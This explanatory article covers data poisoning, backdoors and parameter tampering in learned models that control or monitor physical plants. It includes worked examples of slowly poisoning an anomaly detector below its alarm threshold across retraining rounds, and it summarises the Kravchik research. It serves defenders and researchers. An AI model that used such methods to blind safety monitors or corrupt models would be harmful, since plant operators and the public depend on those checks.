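# Data poisoning and unauthorised model modification in cyber-physical systems

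## Learned models in physical systems and two ways to corrupt them

In a cyber-physical system, such as a water plant, power grid, car or robot, computers sense and control a physical process. Many of these systems now contain learned models, which turn inputs into outputs using numbers (parameters, or weights) that a training procedure has computed from data. An attacker can corrupt such a model in two ways. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Parameter tampering is changing a trained model's parameters without authorisation, in a file, in firmware or in the memory of a running device. Specialists disagree about how serious either attack is in practice, which depends largely on where an attacker could gain access to the data or parameters in a real installation.

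### The control loop

A control loop can keep the water in a tank at a chosen level. A sensor measures the height of the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the same short program repeatedly. The PLC compares the reading with the level the operator wants, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, in this case a pump. The water rises or falls, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. The US standards institute NIST says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. "Operational technology" is the industry's name for computers that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology of an office.

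A supervisory computer, usually known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLC. It gathers readings from many controllers at set intervals, sends the controllers new set points, and supplies the screens operators use to monitor the plant. A data archive, the historian, records sensor readings and equipment states, which makes it an obvious source of training data.

### What the learned model does

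Some learned models detect anomalies. Such a model learns the patterns of normal operation and predicts the sensor readings. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is the residual, and an alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a threshold. For example, if a pump has run for ten minutes but the reported tank level has not changed, the residual is large. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies detectors of this kind that use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly.

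Models also turn camera or lidar data into a list of the lanes, pedestrians and obstacles around a car or robot. Others make forecasts. Kravchik and colleagues mention a model that predicts mass flow in an industrial boiler, and other models use historian data to estimate when a machine will need maintenance. Models can also choose actions, such as steering a vehicle or balancing a load between machines. Engineers sometimes train these action-choosing models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and learns which earn the highest reward.

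The best official overview of these uses is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. It places predictive models mostly in the layers nearest the process. For instance, some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or hold the equipment in a known safe state. Large language models typically appear higher up, in the business network, and work on exported data. The guidance lists "established and potential" uses together in one table, so it doesn't show how common any of them is.

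A model's role determines how directly its errors affect the physical process. A corrupted steering model directly changes how the car moves, while a corrupted anomaly detector does harm indirectly, by failing to flag another attack or a fault, or by raising false alarms, which according to CISA distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns.

### The life of a model

Between the sensor and the working model lie several stages, and each gives an attacker a different opening.

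| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors report and the historian records | The readings, or the stored records |
| Training | A program fits the parameters to the records | The records, their labels, or the training code |
| Approval | Engineers test the model and release it | The test data, or the model before its release |
| Storage | The model file waits on a server | The parameters in the file |
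| Loading | A device copies the file into its memory | The file in transit, or the device's firmware |
| Use | The model processes live readings | The live readings, or the parameters in memory |
| Retraining | Engineers or a scheduled program fit new parameters to newer records | Everything open to change at collection and training |

The last row is included because pumps wear and raw materials vary, so a model trained on last year's records gradually stops fitting the plant. This is called drift. Online retraining corrects for it by periodically training the deployed model on data newly collected from the system it serves, but this also lets anyone who can influence the new readings influence the retrained model.

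Published taxonomies divide this cycle differently. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in NIST's reference taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use two stages, training and deployment. Their nearest term to parameter tampering is "model poisoning", which they class as a training-time attack, although they also describe it as directly modifying a trained model. The term also covers malicious code from suppliers and false updates in federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send parameter updates to a server that combines them. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) has a separate post-training stage, before deployment, for changes to finished parameters. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), which concerns brain-computer interfaces, treats the systems used for deployment and retraining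 as a separate target, because those devices need routine model updates.

The differences matter when someone counts attacks or studies. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers and sorts attacks on industrial models into poisoning, evasion and extraction (querying a model repeatedly to work out its internals). It has no category for overwriting the parameters of a finished model, so a reader could easily conclude that nobody does this.

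### Poisoning, tampering, evasion and spoofing

Sensor spoofing makes a sensor, or the cable or radio link behind it, deliver a false reading. The attack does not require a learned model. In an example from Kravchik and colleagues, the attacker reports a very low level when a tank is full, so the controller, working as designed, keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

Evasion is altering a model's input at the time of use, without changing its training or parameters. Suppose the same plant has an anomaly detector. The crude false reading trips the alarm because it is far from the model's prediction. To evade the detector, an attacker shapes the false readings so that they still mislead the controller but keep the residual below the threshold. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to cause serious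 physical effects while evading a neural-network detector. They offer this as a reason such an attacker might turn to poisoning.

In data poisoning, the false reading may come from the same compromised sensor, but the attacker intends it to enter the training data. The attack need not affect the plant immediately. The damage comes later, when the model has learned from the false records and treats the attacker's planned readings as normal. An attacker can tamper with parameters without false readings, but needs either write access to where the parameters are stored or a way to disturb the memory that holds them, such as causing a bit flip (changing a stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0).

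An attacker who uses evasion must keep it up for as long as they want the effect. The effects of poisoning and tampering last until someone replaces the model, and poisoning can also affect the replacement if engineers train it on an archive that still contains the false records.

Studies of these attacks differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its training procedure, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Vassilev and colleagues note that the white-box assumption is very strong and that researchers adopt it mainly to test a system against the worst case. A successful white-box experiment shows that an attack is possible under those conditions, but not that a typical intruder could carry it out.

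### A worked example

Let the tank's detector contain the simplest possible model, *y = wx*, where *x* is the number of minutes the pump has run, *y* is the rise in the water level in centimetres, and *w* is the only parameter. Training by least squares picks the *w* that makes the sum of the squared gaps between *y* and *wx* as small as possible. For a line through the origin the answer is

*w* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

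The historian holds two genuine records, (1, 2) and (2, 4). They give *w* = (2 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 2, so the model predicts two centimetres a minute.

An attacker now adds one false record, (2, 1.75), to the training data. Training gives *w* = (2 + 8 + 3.5) / (1 + 4 + 4) = 13.5 / 9 = 1.5. Another attacker leaves the data alone and replaces the 2 with 1.5 in the finished model file. The two corrupted models are identical, so an investigator could not tell from the parameter alone which attack took place.

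After two minutes of pumping, the clean model predicts a rise of 4 and the corrupted model predicts 3. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the corrupted detector accepts a false report of 3, which the clean detector would have flagged, and sounds an alarm at the true value of 4. The poisoned fit also makes the false record harder to spot. The false record is off by 2.25 from the clean line, which fits both genuine records exactly. It is off by 1.25 from the poisoned line, and the genuine records are off by 0.5 and 1, so it is still the worst fit, but only narrowly.

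Model signing can detect unauthorised changes to a model file, but not data poisoning. The operator's software computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The device that loads the file recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Any change to the file after signing makes the check fail, unless the attacker has the secret key.

Suppose the operator signs the model straight after training. If the training data were poisoned, training produces 1.5, the operator signs a file containing 1.5, and the signature check passes. If an attacker instead overwrites the parameter after signing, the operator has signed a file containing 2 but the device receives one containing 1.5, so the check fails. A valid signature is evidence that the file has not changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the training data were true. Stronger cryptography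 would not help, because the poisoning happened before the model was signed.

If the historian also signed each training record on arrival, a later check would expose a false record that somebody inserted into the archive afterwards, but not a compromised sensor that had reported 1.75 to the historian. Signing also misses tampering that happens before the operator signs the file, or in working memory after the device has checked it.

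### What the attacker is trying to achieve

An attack on availability aims to make the model generally useless, by causing widespread errors or so many false alarms that operators switch it off. An attack on integrity aims to cause an error the attacker has chosen, such as making a detector miss one particular attack. The integrity attacker usually wants the model to work normally otherwise, because visible failures invite investigation. Kravchik and colleagues count poisoning as successful only if the detector misses the planned attack and raises no false alarms on normal data.

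The tank model could not meet that standard, because changing its single parameter shifts every prediction. Larger models give the attacker more parameters to exploit. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that deep neural networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned examples without performing noticeably worse on ordinary ones.

A backdoor is the most selective form of corruption, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in a camera image. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer, or by altering the parameters directly. The attacker must later get the trigger in front of the sensor, which in a physical system may mean placing an object on a road or a factory floor.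 The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the corrupted model does what the attacker intended. Researchers usually report it alongside the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because a high success rate matters little if the model performs too poorly for anyone to deploy it.

The distinction between availability and integrity is less clear than the definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues classify the poisoning of industrial attack detectors as an availability violation, but they describe real attacks going undetected as a result, which seems to fit their own definition of an integrity violation better.

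### What the physical process changes

In a control loop, a model's output acts on the process that produces its next input, so one wrong output can affect later readings. Purely digital systems often lack this feedback. A spam filter that misjudges one message does not alter the next. But if a corrupted model estimates a tank's level at ten per cent below its true value, the pump runs longer, and every later reading comes from a fuller tank. Feedback can let an error build up, but it can also correct one, as when a controller restores the level after a single bad reading.

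Most installations combine several models with ordinary sensors and controllers. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) represents such a combination as a state machine, a set of operating states with rules for moving between them. The attacker's best action depends on the system's current state and on the machine's other parameters. An error rate measured on the model alone is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in the plant, and can overstate or understate the effect of an attack.

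Timing requirements and old equipment limit what defenders can do. A security check that delays a controller beyond its cycle time is a fault, and rebooting, which is common in office systems, may be unacceptable while a process is running. NIST gives the typical lifetime of operational equipment as 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office systems. Much of the older equipment lacks encryption or the spare computing power to add it, so some devices may be unable to verify a signature. Both the vendor and the plant's owner must test software changes thoroughly, and owners plan outages days or weeks ahead, so an operator who discovers a corrupted model may be unable to replace it quickly. However, infrequent model updates also give an attacker few chances to poison a new version.

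Corrupting a learned model in a physical system can lead to injury, environmental damage and broken equipment. In their survey, Kim and colleagues warn that manipulated industrial models may cause physical harm. However, to show that AI risks are "no longer theoretical", they cite an incident in which attackers used the language model Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations, and they report no corrupted training data or parameters and no physical damage in that case.

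Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. A float switch wired independently of the PLC would stop the pump at a set height whatever the value of *w*. Engineers traditionally kept these systems physically separate from the control network, but NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, and a few vendors sell both in a single device.

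## Three views of how serious the threat is

All sides agree that an attacker could corrupt a learned model, but they disagree about how often a real attacker could or would want to, and about whether operators need special defences for their models. Attack researchers and government agencies treat the threat as practical and growing. Sceptics within machine-learning security reply that researchers assume attackers have more access than they really do, and that easier attacks exist. Some industrial security engineers think their existing practices cover most of the risk.

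### A practical and growing threat

Operators do not fully control what their models learn from or where the models come from. CISA says that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and it expects more devices that use AI to modify control. The operator may not know where the vendor hosts the model or what the vendor does with the plant's data. CISA therefore wants operators to establish where their training data are stored and who can change them, and to guard against risks including intentional or accidental data poisoning.

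Compromised sensors are another opening wherever a plant uses online retraining, as in the attacks that Kravchik and colleagues study.

Manipulated data or models could cause physical harm. CISA warns that they could bypass safety measures, and by "safety" it means the safety of people and property near the equipment. Its examples include dams, wastewater treatment and systems that deliver chemicals. Even a small change can be enough. In the tank example, changing one parameter from 2 to 1.5 hid a false reading.

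Attack researchers also answer the complaint that their experiments assume the attacker knows too much. They cite the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, because secrets leak. In the main sceptical paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) accept part of this argument. They call it appropriate for researchers to test systems against an attacker with perfect knowledge, and add that such knowledge is easy to get when the code is public, as it is for the driver-assistance program OpenPilot.

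They also describe attacks that target something other than the model itself. Hong and colleagues interfered with the hardware. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov corrupted the model by altering the source code that builds it, without changing the training data. Nassi and colleagues made real cars stop by showing them "phantom" human figures with no depth. The cars' models were intact, so this experiment supports the claim about physical effects but not the claim that attackers can corrupt models.

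There is less evidence that the threat is growing. CISA's table of risks lists effects and remedies but not likelihoods. In autumn 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that the spread of AI in operational technology was creating new attack surfaces, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, but new attack surfaces will not necessarily lead to more attacks.

### Easier attacks exist

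The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper refers to computing gradients, a common method in research on attacks. A gradient measures how a model's output changes when each part of its input changes slightly. For the tank model *y = wx*, the gradient is *w*, since one more minute of pumping raises the prediction by *w* centimetres. With the gradient of a large model, an attacker can calculate a small change to the input that produces a wrong answer. But computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, and estimating it can take a great many queries. They argue that real attackers guess instead, and that guessing often works.

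Three case studies support this. The first is Facebook's spam defence, whose four layers check in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual patterns of activity and forbidden content. Only the last makes much use of the deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four, and typically cannot tell which one stopped a failed attempt.

The second case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the model. The tricks were crude, with logos blurred, cropped or stretched and company names altered or missing. Phishers have used similar methods to fool text-recognition software for decades. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from an image whether its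 maker guessed or calculated how to fool the model. In their 2023 conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

The third case is a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them. The winning team used only 320 queries, so its attack took the least effort by the usual academic measure. However, its two members took 42 days, while a single contestant who used 608 queries finished in 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their effort, but query counts clearly leave out much of the work an attack takes.

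The researchers then read 88 papers on attacks and defences presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20 per cent of the papers included experiments on real systems, and 27 per cent did not mention costs. Apruzzese and colleagues want such studies to begin with the attacker's costs and benefits, which determine how likely an attack is. The likelihood and the damage together give the risk, and a defence makes sense if it costs much less than the loss it prevents.

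By this reasoning, a simple attack on the tank makes more sense. An intruder who can already send commands to the PLC could just switch the pump on. Poisoning the detector beforehand takes time, knowledge of the process and a round of retraining, and it helps only if the detector would otherwise expose the intruder too soon.

It is unclear how far the case studies apply to physical systems. All three concern evasion of online detectors, where spammers and phishers lose little by failing and can try again. Someone who wants to wreck a particular plant may have only one chance, and a good reason to silence its alarms first. Apruzzese and colleagues don't rule out powerful attackers targeting the models in real systems, and by their cost rule such attackers could justify expensive defences.

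The sceptical view is still current. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks impractical against models that detect intrusions in network traffic, because outsiders cannot see inside these models, the models are not designed to answer outsiders' queries, and the measured features of network traffic constrain one another.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tested the complaint about access by asking 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach. Most of the published poisoning attacks they examined assume that the attacker can alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. That range was the least common in practice, because organisations tended to take either little or much of their data from public sources. Most gave outsiders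 no access to the final training set.

Even so, Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six kinds of attack they studied, including poisoning and backdoors, are relevant in practice. Attackers could tamper with public data or with the third-party models that about half the respondents adapt. The survey covered many industries and did not single out plant operators, whose data come largely from their own equipment.

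### Established industrial security covers most of the risk

Scott Reynolds says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant that follows the ISA/IEC 62443 standards for securing industrial control systems should have "little risk from embedded AI". Reynolds is a senior security and network engineering manager at Johns Manville, a US building materials maker, and was the 2025 president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops the standards.

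He bases this view on how the standards divide a plant. Engineers group equipment into zones and allow traffic between zones only through defined channels, called conduits. Equipment can then communicate only with what the operator has explicitly approved. If an embedded model tries to contact anything else outside its zone, the network blocks it.

The same reasoning extends to many forms of poisoning and tampering. An outsider has to reach the historian or the model file before changing either, and may need the same stolen password to overwrite a model as to overwrite a control program. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control equipment, says in the same article that AI "doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed".

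Coffey's colleague Lauren Blocker points to an IBM survey in which almost all the organisations that reported AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. This suggests that basic failures matter, but the figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of organisations without breaches lacked those controls.

Reynolds's assurance depends on good practice. In Control Global's *ISA shows how to segment networks for security*, he warns of trouble where corporate and industrial networks trust each other by default. He also wants acceptance tests for new equipment to include cybersecurity.

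Blocking unapproved connections does not stop every attack. A compromised sensor can send false readings along an approved connection, and a vendor can deliver an already corrupted model through the proper channel. Reynolds does not discuss either case in the article.

### Where the views are compatible

An operator could hold all three views at once: the attacks are possible, few attackers would choose them today, and good ordinary security would stop most of those who did.

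The holders of these views agree on some points. CISA says that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. The NSA recommends "zero trust", in which a network keeps verifying users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside. Reynolds cites the same idea in support of zones and conduits. *Building a Resilient World*, from ISA, the society he led, calls ISA/IEC 62443 a comprehensive foundation but asks for additional controls against adversarial manipulation of AI from the start.

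*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) combines the sceptics' argument with the engineers'. It uses a simple cost model to argue that attacks on learned models are improbable in most business contexts, and it proposes general design choices that reduce the risk. Its conclusion about most businesses may not hold for a dam, where one successful attack could do far more damage.

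The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. An operator with a limited budget has to choose between model-specific defences, such as screening training data or testing for backdoors, and ordinary controls. The right choice depends on several questions of fact.

### Where the views part

The holders of these views have not published forecasts on each question, so the predictions in this table are inferences from their arguments.

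| Question | The threat is practical and growing | Easier attacks exist | Established security covers most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers reach the training data? | Yes, through sensors, suppliers and public data | Sometimes, but seldom as much of it as studies assume | Rarely, if the plant separates its networks properly |
| Does poison survive a physical process? | Yes, if the attacker understands the process | Less often than in the laboratory, and at a high cost in expertise | Sometimes, but existing alarms and safety systems limit the harm |
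| Can attackers reach the parameters? | Yes, through suppliers, updates and hardware | Rarely, and those who can have simpler options | Rarely, if access controls work |
| Can operators detect tampering? | Often not, because the model otherwise works normally | Often, because other parts of the system provide checks | Usually, by monitoring for unauthorised changes |
| Why are there few reported incidents? | Victims do not recognise them, and many uses are new | Attackers seldom bother | Ordinary controls stop them |

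The argument about training data is partly about how much of it an attacker must falsify. In the worked example, one false record moved *w* from 2 to 1.5, but it made up a third of the data. If the historian holds 500 copies of each genuine record, the same false record gives *w* = (5,000 + 3.5) / (2,500 + 4) ≈ 1.998. The attacker would need 500 false records to bring *w* down to 1.5. In a large neural network, which can memorise odd examples, a much smaller share of false records may be enough to install a backdoor.

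Grosse and colleagues asked mainly about access that organisations knowingly give to outsiders, so their results would not include a sensor that an intruder had secretly taken over. They acknowledge that the real threat may be greater.

The sceptics' point about network traffic has a close parallel in the physical process. Someone who edits a data file can write any number into it, but readings in a plant have to agree with one another. If the reported water level is rising, the inflow meter should show water coming in. A false reading can also make the controller act, which changes later readings, and the attacker has to keep those plausible too. An attacker who knows the process well might be able to do this. Experiments on plant data can measure how much knowledge and control it takes.

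Read access to a model's parameters is different from write access, and Apruzzese and colleagues complain that papers often fail to say which they mean. Read access helps an attacker plan evasion, but tampering requires write access or a way to disturb the memory. An attacker who can tamper with the model could often change a set point or a control program too, so the sceptics have reason to ask why they would bother with the model. The reason may be concealment. Operators can see a set point on their screens and engineers can read a control program, but a changed parameter is harder to notice because it is one unfamiliar number among thousands or millions.

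How easily tampering can be detected is disputed, and the answer depends on how the change was made. Blocker recommends watching for unexpected changes to configurations, even when a legitimate account makes them. That could catch an overwritten model file if the plant monitors its model files. Such monitoring, like model signing, would be less useful against poisoned data. Tests on ordinary data may also miss a backdoor, because that data is unlikely to contain the trigger.

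The scarcity of reports is the hardest evidence to interpret, because several quantities determine how many successful attacks become public:

reports = attempts × share that succeed × share that victims recognise × share that victims disclose

The number of reported attacks alone is not enough to tell whether attacks are rare or are common but mostly hidden. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts and half succeed, but victims recognise only 2 per cent of the successes and disclose half of those, which produces one report. Four attempts would also produce one report if two succeeded and victims recognised both but disclosed only one.

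Apruzzese and colleagues found only a handful of relevant entries when they searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI incident reports. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems may partly explain such low numbers. If the main reason is that victims fail to recognise attacks, reports should rise as investigators get better tools. The sceptics would expect attacks on models to stay rare as long as easier methods work. If ordinary controls keep the number down, incidents should be concentrated in plants that lack them.

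## Poisoning a plant's attack detector through its sensors

An attacker who controls one sensor in a plant can try to poison the anomaly detector that checks its readings. The attacker reports slightly false values through many rounds of retraining, until the detector accepts a reading that would once have set off its alarm. Moshe Kravchik of Ben-Gurion University in Israel and his co-authors published three papers on this attack between 2020 and 2022. They first concluded that the detectors resist poisoning, but reported ten months later that poisoning usually works. In 2022 they succeeded in poisoning a detector in a simulated chemical plant, but only by predicting how the plant would react.

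### How the detector works

An autoencoder can expose a false reading from the tank in the earlier example. Every genuine record of pumping time and water rise, (*x*, *y*), lies on the line *y* = 2*x*, so one number, the position along the line, is enough to rebuild both readings. The simplest autoencoder, trained on such records, rebuilds (2, 4) exactly. If a compromised sensor reports a rise of only 3 after two minutes, the autoencoder returns the nearest point on the line, (1.6, 3.2), which differs from the reported readings by 0.4 and 0.2.

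In the detectors that Kravchik and colleagues attacked, the residual at any moment is the largest of these gaps, here 0.4. The alarm sounds only if the residual stays above the threshold throughout a short window. With a threshold of 0.2, residuals of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.18 would not trigger it, because the last is below the threshold. Requiring a full window prevents false alarms from brief spikes, but it also lets an attacker exceed the threshold briefly without being detected.

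Real detectors examine several signals over windows of time, and the number of time steps in a window is called the sequence length. The windows overlap, so each reading appears in several. A false reading therefore has to fit the readings before and after it, which makes a time series harder to poison than a table of unrelated records.

### Why retraining exposes it

A detector that never retrained would be safe from this attack, but it might not stay useful for long. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two recordings from the same test plant. The process had drifted so far between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one until the researchers retrained it.

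In all three papers, the attacker has taken over a sensor in the field, for instance by replacing it or sending false data down its cable. The PLC is in a guarded location, and the attacker cannot enter the network between it and the supervisory computers. The PLC and the detector receive the same false readings. Earlier studies of evasion often let the attacker send different readings to each.

As a precaution, the operator retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps out sudden changes but not slow ones, because retraining is meant to follow slow changes.

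A toy detector shows how an attacker could exploit this. It accepts any reading within 0.2 of its centre, which is the average of its latest retraining set. The centre starts at 0, and the attacker wants the detector to accept a reading of 1. In each round, the attacker sets half of the retraining data exactly 0.2 above the centre, the highest value that raises no alarm, and the other half averages to the centre. Each retraining moves the centre up by 0.1. After eight rounds the centre is at 0.8, so the detector accepts a reading of 1.

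With a threshold of 0.05, each round moves the centre by only 0.025. The centre also has further to go, because it must reach 0.95 before the detector accepts 1. That takes 38 rounds. In general,

rounds = (*d* − *t*) / (*s* × *t*)

where *d* is the distance to the reading the attacker wants accepted, *t* is the threshold and *s* is the poisoned share of each retraining set. If the plant retrained weekly, the lower threshold would stretch the attack from two months to almost nine.

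The example makes the attack easier by assuming that the other half of the data moves along with the centre, which could happen if the attacker falsified those readings too. If half the readings are true and stay at 0, the centre climbs to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on but never reaches 0.2, and the detector never accepts a reading as high as 0.4.

The attacker also risks alerting the operator, because once the centre has passed 0.2, a true reading of 0 sets off the alarm. A detector with a single centre can't accept both 0 and 1 with such a narrow threshold. An autoencoder might accept both, because it can learn that a value is normal in one combination of circumstances and abnormal in another.

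### The attacker's calculation

Kravchik and colleagues describe poisoning as an optimisation problem on two levels. The attacker chooses the poison, *P*. The operator then unknowingly trains the detector on the genuine data, *T*, together with *P*. The attacker wants the resulting detector to reconstruct the planned attack, *A*, as accurately as if it were normal. In symbols:

- The attacker chooses *P* to make *E*(*A*, *ŵ*) as small as possible.
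- The operator's training program chooses the parameters *ŵ* to make *E*(*T* and *P* together, *ŵ*) as small as possible.
- The poison must raise no alarm: *R*(*P*, *ŵ*) ≤ *t*.
- Normal readings, *N*, must raise no alarm either: *R*(*N*, *ŵ*) ≤ *t*.

Here *E* is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors, and *R* is the residual that the alarm compares with the threshold *t*. The toy detector fails the last condition once its centre has moved too far.

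The attacker can reduce the error on *A* only by changing what the detector learns, and training adjusts the detector's parameters many times. The researchers tried two methods. Interpolation moves normal readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that don't trigger the alarm. Back-gradient optimisation runs training in reverse to estimate how a small change in the poison would alter the final parameters, then changes the poison in the direction that best reduces the error on *A*.

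Both methods need a copy of the detector to test the poison on, so the papers assume a white-box attacker. This assumption is awkward because the detector runs in the control network, which the same attacker supposedly cannot enter. Kravchik and colleagues reply that a well-informed attacker is not unrealistic, since state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial plants. Such a group might well steal the model, but it would then have got further into the plant than the papers assume.

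### From resistance to success

In *Can't Boil This Frog* (February 2020), Kravchik and Shabtai tested both methods, first on artificial waves and then on SWaT, a public set of recordings from a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. SWaT contains seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks, such as falsely reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows.

The researchers used ten of the attacks that falsified sensor readings. They left out five others because the normal behaviour of those sensors had changed between the two recordings and the model predicted them badly. This is a limitation, since such changes are the reason for retraining a model online.

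They concluded that the detector was resilient against all ten attacks, mainly because the false readings were so extreme. In one attack, the false water level reached 1.814 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. Earlier tests on artificial waves had suggested that this would be a problem. With short overlapping sequences, neither method could hide a significant attack that pushed the wave above its usual peak, although both could hide some that stayed within its normal range.

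Kravchik and Shabtai then made the attacks smaller, and four of the ten got past the detector. Adding two related signals to the model blocked three of them. The fourth had needed no poison, because its residual was already below the threshold of 0.2, but neither poisoning method could hide it when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1. They suggested that the detectors were robust because physical laws tie the readings together, and perhaps because the models were too small to learn an attack without making their other predictions worse.

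In December 2020 Kravchik and colleagues, who now included Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, reported the opposite result for seven of the same ten attacks. Interpolation hid six of the seven at every sequence length they tried, and the seventh only at the shortest. Across the 28 combinations of attack and length, interpolation succeeded in 25 and back-gradient optimisation in 20. They did not cite the February paper or explain the reversal, but many settings differed between the two papers.

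| Setting | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, on level, flow and pressure sensors | Seven of the ten, all on tank-level sensors |
| False readings | Recorded during the attacks, then reduced in size | Simulated by altering normal records |
| Scale of normal readings | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Limit on the model's output | None mentioned | Between −1 and 1 |
| Sequence length | 2 | 2, 10, 20 and 30 |
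| Signals in each model | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
| Initial training data | About ten times the length of the attack | The whole training set |
| Error at which training stopped | 0.01 | 0.001, with no false alarms |
| Alarm threshold | 0.2, or 0.1 in one follow-up test | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |

The new false readings are probably the most important change. SWaT does not record what the sensors would have shown without an attack, and the researchers could not reliably reconstruct those values, so they applied similar changes to normal records. The largest simulated change was 1.0, the full width of the normal range. The two papers measure attack size differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the three attacks dropped in December included those with by far the largest listed size, 22.6.

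The number of signals in the model does not explain the reversal. In February, a model with four signals from the first tank blocked two of the reduced attacks, but in December, one or two poison samples corrupted models with the same four signals at the shortest sequence length. The suggestion about small models also looks doubtful, because longer sequences need larger networks, which usually took more poison to corrupt.

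Both papers used a threshold of 0.2, but the artificial waves ran from −1 to 1 in February and from −0.5 to 0.5 in December. The threshold therefore rose from a tenth of the signal's range to a fifth. This made the alarm less strict and may partly explain why some attacks above the wave's peak now succeeded. It can't explain the SWaT results, because the SWaT scale was one unit wide in both papers.

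Nobody changed these settings one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The December paper shows that the detectors can be vulnerable, but not that the February result was wrong for the extreme attacks in the original recordings.

Some of the December results also favour defenders. On the artificial waves, many attacks required several times as much poison as genuine training data. Given unlimited time, the researchers could make the detector accept any attack that its output limit allowed, but they note that natural drift would undo such slow poisoning and that an operator might notice it. On SWaT, interpolation needed between 1 and 39 poison samples. If an attacker could add only one sample at each weekly retraining, adding 39 would take nine months.

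Computing the poison is less of an obstacle. The slowest setting took 84 seconds per step, and the researchers allowed at most 300 steps, for a maximum of about seven hours. They call their methods too slow for real-time use, but an attacker who had to wait a week for the next retraining would have plenty of time.

### How the plant reacts to the poison

The experiments of 2020 used recordings, which cannot react to false readings as a running plant does.

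Suppose the PLC keeps a tank at 100 centimetres, and the attacker makes the level sensor read 10 centimetres too low. The PLC receives a reading of 90 and runs the pump until the sensor reads 100 again, when the true level is 110. The historian still contains readings close to 100, so the detector learns little about low levels. But the historian also records the pump's extra running time, which might set off the alarm. If the attacker made the sensor report a constant 90 instead, the PLC would keep pumping until the tank overflowed or a safety device stopped it, perhaps long before the next retraining.

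Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In the version they used, twenty controllers keep the process stable, and it shuts down if certain pressures, levels or temperatures cross a safety limit. The attacker controls one sensor and wants to force a shutdown in a different part of the plant, after the false readings have stopped, so that the cause is harder to find.

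It was hard to find any attack that did this, even without a detector. The controllers coped with small and medium false readings, while large ones caused an immediate shutdown. In one attack that worked, a sensor overstated the flow out of the separator vessel. The controller partly closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up. When the false readings stopped, the controller received the true, low flow reading and opened the valve. Liquid rushed into the next vessel and raised the level there past the safety limit.

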